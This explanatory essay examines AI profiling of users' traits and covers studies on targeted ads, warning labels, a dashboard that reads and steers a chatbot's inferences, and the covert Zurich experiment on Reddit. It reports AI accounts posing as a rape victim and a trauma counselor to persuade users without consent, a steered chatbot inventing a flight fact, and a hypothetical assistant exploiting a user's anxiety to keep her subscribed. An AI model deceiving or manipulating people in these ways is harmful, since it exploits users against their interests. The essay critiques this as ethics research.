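*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reused the beauty ads from the Facebook experiments, five written for extraverts and five for introverts. In the first experiment, 284 British women judged whether each ad was aimed at someone with their personality. Beforehand, about half answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they ranked among 100 random people. The rest got a questionnaire and feedback about how readily they take to technology. Women who got the extraversion feedback judged 90% of the ads correctly, compared with 64% for the others.

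A second experiment, with 544 participants, tested parts of this procedure separately. Those who answered the extraversion questions but got no feedback were right 83% of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as those who read about attitudes to technology (70%). Knowing which trait the advertiser had used didn't help unless people also thought about their own level of it.

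The 90% is partly due to how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the woman's questionnaire result, which she had just seen in the feedback, so she only had to tell a lively ad from a quiet one. If women in both groups could do that 90% of the time, those without feedback would judge 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of the ads correctly, where p is the share who placed themselves on the same side of the average as the questionnaire did. This equals 64% when p is about two-thirds. The women may therefore have learned from the feedback how the questionnaire classified them, but little about advertising. The 83% is better evidence that reflection helps, because those participants didn't know their results.

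Every ad in the test was also aimed at one personality or the other, which is unlikely in an ordinary feed. If one in 20 ads in a woman's feed were matched to her personality, and she correctly judged nine in ten of both the matched and unmatched ads, about two-thirds of the ads she flagged as matched would be false alarms.

The skill also seems specific to the trait. Thinking about extraversion wouldn't help the accountant recognize an appeal to her anxiety, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues accept that a useful tool would have to cover several traits. They suggest offering it on an independent website or even a printed flyer, so it doesn't depend on a platform's cooperation. Independence also matters because a platform that gave people the questionnaire could use their answers to target them.

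### Warnings on targeted ads

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues didn't measure whether women who recognized a targeted ad found it less persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings made targeted ads less persuasive. Its three studies used real political ads and people who were high or low in openness. Each participant rated five ads that didn't target their level of openness and ten that did. Five of the targeted ads came with a pop-up that stayed on the screen until the participant closed it. In the second and third studies, the pop-up warned that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably because of psychological microtargeting.

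| Average persuasiveness (1–5) | Not targeted | Targeted, with warning | Targeted, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (666 people) | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Study 2a (432 people) | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Study 2b (669 people) | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the last study, and barely (p = .046). Carrella and colleagues consider the effect practically equivalent to zero in all three studies because it was reliably smaller than 0.126 points, a tenth of a standard deviation. But the entire advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still fallen within that limit. Averaging the three regression estimates, weighted by precision, gives a reduction of about 0.04 points from an advantage of about 0.18, so the warning may have removed roughly a quarter of the advantage.

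The comparison ads were also a poor fit for the people who saw them. If part of the gap arose because those ads put people off, a warning on the matched ads couldn't have removed that part.

Carrella and colleagues suggest other reasons why the warning had so little effect. Participants knew that the targeting used a survey they had answered themselves, which probably seemed fairer than covert tracking. Some may have taken the pop-up as a sign that the ad would suit them. The ratings also included whether people liked the ad, and someone can like an ad and still refuse to act on it.

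### Noticing an influence and resisting it

A pop-up warning only makes people aware of an unwanted influence. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct for such an influence, people must also want to do so, know in which direction and how far it has moved them, and be able to adjust their judgment by that amount.

Suppose the assistant tells the accountant that it mentioned her savings because her profile describes her as anxious. This gives her reason to suspect its choice of facts, but her savings will still last only four months. She may discount that fact too little, so that the profile still influences her, or discount it too much and quit without a contract. She would be better off seeing the answer the assistant would have given without the profile.

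These results also pose a problem for Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden influence. If a company told its users about the tailoring, it would largely answer the objection that its influence is hidden, but it could still keep most of the advantage.

### A dashboard for a chatbot's estimates

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that displays a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. Users can change these estimates to see how the chatbot's answers would change. The tool doesn't include personality. The chatbot was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that is now very old.

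To train the readout, the researchers needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 invent 13,900 of them, specifying one attribute of the user each time. To each conversation they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the chatbot's activations at the last word, which are 5,120 numbers in each layer of the network. For each category, such as adolescents, a logistic regression found the weights that best separated its members from everyone else:

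p = σ(x · θ)

x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and the function σ converts their weighted sum, x · θ, into a probability. The best readouts were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations that the researchers had held back.

To let users change an estimate, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of weights on the activations at the end of the user's message. These weights define a direction v in the space of activations. While the chatbot wrote its answer, the tool added 8v to the activations in ten layers to push them toward a setting such as "older adult". GPT-4 compared answers generated under opposite settings and matched them to the right settings for 93% to 100% of the test questions.

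The changes affected facts as well as tone. When asked about traveling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried the dashboard while asking a chatbot for an outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. After six exchanges, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, accuracy was higher for men (70%) than for women (59%). One man learned from a wrong estimate on the dashboard that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses because it treated him as a woman. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

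Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to control them (6.0). But five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates. Accuracy is a weak reason for trust, though, because a manipulator would also want an accurate profile.

With a similar control for neuroticism, the accountant could run the profile-change test herself. If moving the slider changed the advice from "stay" to "quit", she would learn more than she could from a pop-up. But a readout for neuroticism could be much less accurate than one for gender. Invented anxious characters probably express their anxiety more plainly than real people do, so a readout trained on them might seem excellent but work poorly for someone like the accountant. The study also didn't test whether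 the dashboard led people to better decisions or made them harder to persuade.

### Rewording a question before sending it

Dash and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT's saved notes, designed a tool called Attribution Shield to keep sensitive information out of a profile. It reads a user's message, predicts what ChatGPT might save from it, warns of anything sensitive and suggests a less revealing version. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

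The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. Two of the researchers judged that the new wording revealed less about the user in at least 96% of cases, and that the answer remained as useful in 87% with one version and 91% with the other. No users tried the tool, and the test didn't check whether ChatGPT saved fewer notes. ChatGPT can still save a note about the user after an impersonal question. For example, it concluded from a request for bands similar to Nirvana that the user likes Nirvana.

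Rewording a question worsens the answer most when the answer depends on the person asking. If the tool turned the accountant's question about her four months of savings into "How much should people save before quitting?", she would get a rule of thumb that might not fit her rent. Rewording is safest for general questions, where the assistant has little need for a profile. Someone also has to run the tool, which reads every message she writes.

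### The covert experiment on Reddit

A warning or a dashboard can't help people who don't know they are dealing with an AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, others challenge it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

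In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalized replies, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, but not their personality. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content.

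| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Human comments | 2.7% |

The researchers had therefore profiled the forum's members for a benefit too small to detect. Personalized and generic replies differed by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way if the groups were of equal size. The AI's large lead over humans is also hard to interpret, because each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure covers everyone who replied. The researchers also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted.

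The researchers hadn't asked the posters, the moderators or Reddit for permission. Some accounts used invented identities that gave their arguments authority, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to the model that did the profiling. The instructions falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

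The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that the researchers never sought ethics approval for their switch to personalized replies, the part of the study most relevant to profiling.

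In April 2025 the moderators told the forum's members what had happened and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication because it judged the insights important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before such experiments. Swissinfo reported that the regional data protection commissioner was also concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

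The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the experiment, arguing that the subject was important, that posters had asked for opposing arguments, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. They also said the personalization was limited to broad demographic attributes. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* points out that they had preregistered a plan to instruct the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

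In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may go without consent. The risk must be no greater than that of daily life, the question must be unanswerable by any other method, and the knowledge must be worth it. The researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterward and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably exceeded the risk of daily life. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as someone studying a school asks its administration.

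The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without spoiling the experiment. Their best argument, that telling each poster would have spoiled it, doesn't apply to the moderators. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They might have refused this time, but expecting a refusal doesn't justify failing to ask.

### The ethics of psychological testing

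Psychologists who give personality tests work under stricter rules than the Zurich researchers followed. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires them to explain the purpose of the assessment, who else will be involved and the limits of confidentiality, and to get consent. They must use tests shown to be reliable and valid for the kind of person they are testing, and take reasonable steps to explain the results. But consent can be implied when, for example, testing is a routine part of applying for a job, and an applicant may not get an explanation of the results if the psychologist made that clear beforehand.

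An assistant that scores the accountant's neuroticism from her career questions could fail every one of these requirements. She might not know that it had assessed her or why. It might use a model whose estimates barely correlate with questionnaire scores when people make ordinary requests. Nobody would go over the score with her to find out whether it was wrong.

The code binds psychologists, not software companies, and applying it to every adjustment of tone would be unreasonable. A shop assistant can speak gently to a nervous customer without asking for her written consent, but he doesn't record that she is nervous and consult the record a year later when she asks about a loan. The case for borrowing from testing ethics is strongest when an AI assistant stores a user's trait or uses it outside the conversation in which it appeared.

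### Five possible norms

The ethics of psychological testing and the experiments above suggest five norms for trait profiles. Some overlap with legal duties, but a company could adopt all five even where the law does not require them.

Under the first norm, a company would ask for permission separately for each purpose. The accountant could let the assistant use her questionnaire to set its tone but not to choose ads. Consent fatigue is a serious problem for this norm, because people who face many requests stop reading them, as they do with cookie banners, and their consent then protects the company more than the user. Longer explanations may not help, since reading a description of extraversion did not help participants in Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' experiment. Asking less often might help. If the assistant could remember plain facts without extra permission, most people would see only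 one request, when it was about to store or use a trait for the first time.

Users should also be able to read and correct their profiles. Some would delete unflattering descriptions that are true and useful, and developers might respond by flattering everyone, as in Mikhail Parakhin's story about users who objected to "narcissistic tendencies". These risks matter less if the profile affects only tone, since people are entitled to choose how an assistant talks to them. Some profiles have no text to read, which is a bigger problem. The dashboard shows one way to display an estimate that exists only in a model's activations. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that even deleting a user's data may be difficult once it has been used to train a model.

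A third norm would let traits change the style of an answer but not its recommendations. This would sometimes make the assistant less useful, because an adviser who knows that a client is very introverted should probably mention that a job consists of cold calls. The assistant can avoid much of this loss by describing the calls to everyone and asking the accountant how she feels about them.

Style and substance are also hard to separate. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for smartwatch ads in different styles, it omitted most of the watch's functions from one ad. In the Hawaii example, changing the setting produced a false claim about flights. A developer could use the profile-change test to check compliance. But even if the facts stayed the same, their order could affect the accountant's choice, so the norm would reduce the influence of her profile without eliminating it.

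The fourth norm would bar the use of traits for third parties, such as advertisers, employers and political campaigns. The usual objection, that advertising pays for free access, has less force here because companies can choose ads by topic and the evidence that matching ads to personality sells much is weak. The norm's main defect is that it leaves out the provider. In the invented case of the career assistant, the company used the accountant's worries to stop her from canceling its own product. The norm should therefore cover any use of a trait against the user's interest to benefit someone else, including the provider.

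Consent to profiling is freely given only if people who refuse get equal service. Service can't be fully equal if profiles improve answers, but a company could give those who refuse the same model, price, usage limits and factual accuracy, so that they lose only what depends on the missing data. Even this might cost the company money if it had counted on earning something from the profiles. It also requires a good default, because a chatbot with no declared profile may still treat a woman's question differently from a man's, as some of the dashboard's users discovered.

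### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in late 2025, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describe how each company's models should behave. Both come closest to the norm on style and recommendations. OpenAI tells its models not to change the facts in an answer based on how the user phrases the question, and not to change position just to agree with someone. It also forbids steering users through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. An assistant could follow these rules and still reassure the accountant first, as long as it gave her the same facts.

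Anthropic permits Claude to appeal to emotion only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to consider whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, a test much like the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. The message about the accountant's savings would probably break this rule.

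Neither document requires a model to get a user's permission before inferring a trait. Both let a business keep its instructions to the model confidential, though the model may not lie about them. So if the career company's system prompt described the accountant as high in neuroticism, the model could decline to show her that line. These rules fall short of the norm that users can read their profiles, and of what testing ethics normally requires.

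Dash and colleagues describe OpenAI's separate policy for ChatGPT's memory, relying partly on a copy of GPT-5's system prompt posted online. Under this policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive data, overly personal details or short-lived facts unless the user asks it to. Personality isn't among the policy's examples of sensitive data, so a note about the accountant's fear of failure would break the policy only if it counted as overly personal.

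The norms on third parties and equal service concern companies' decisions about data, prices and advertising. A model has little control over these decisions, so a document about its behavior can't settle them. For example, ChatGPT could follow the Model Spec in every answer to the accountant while a separate system used the same conversation to choose the ad shown below it.
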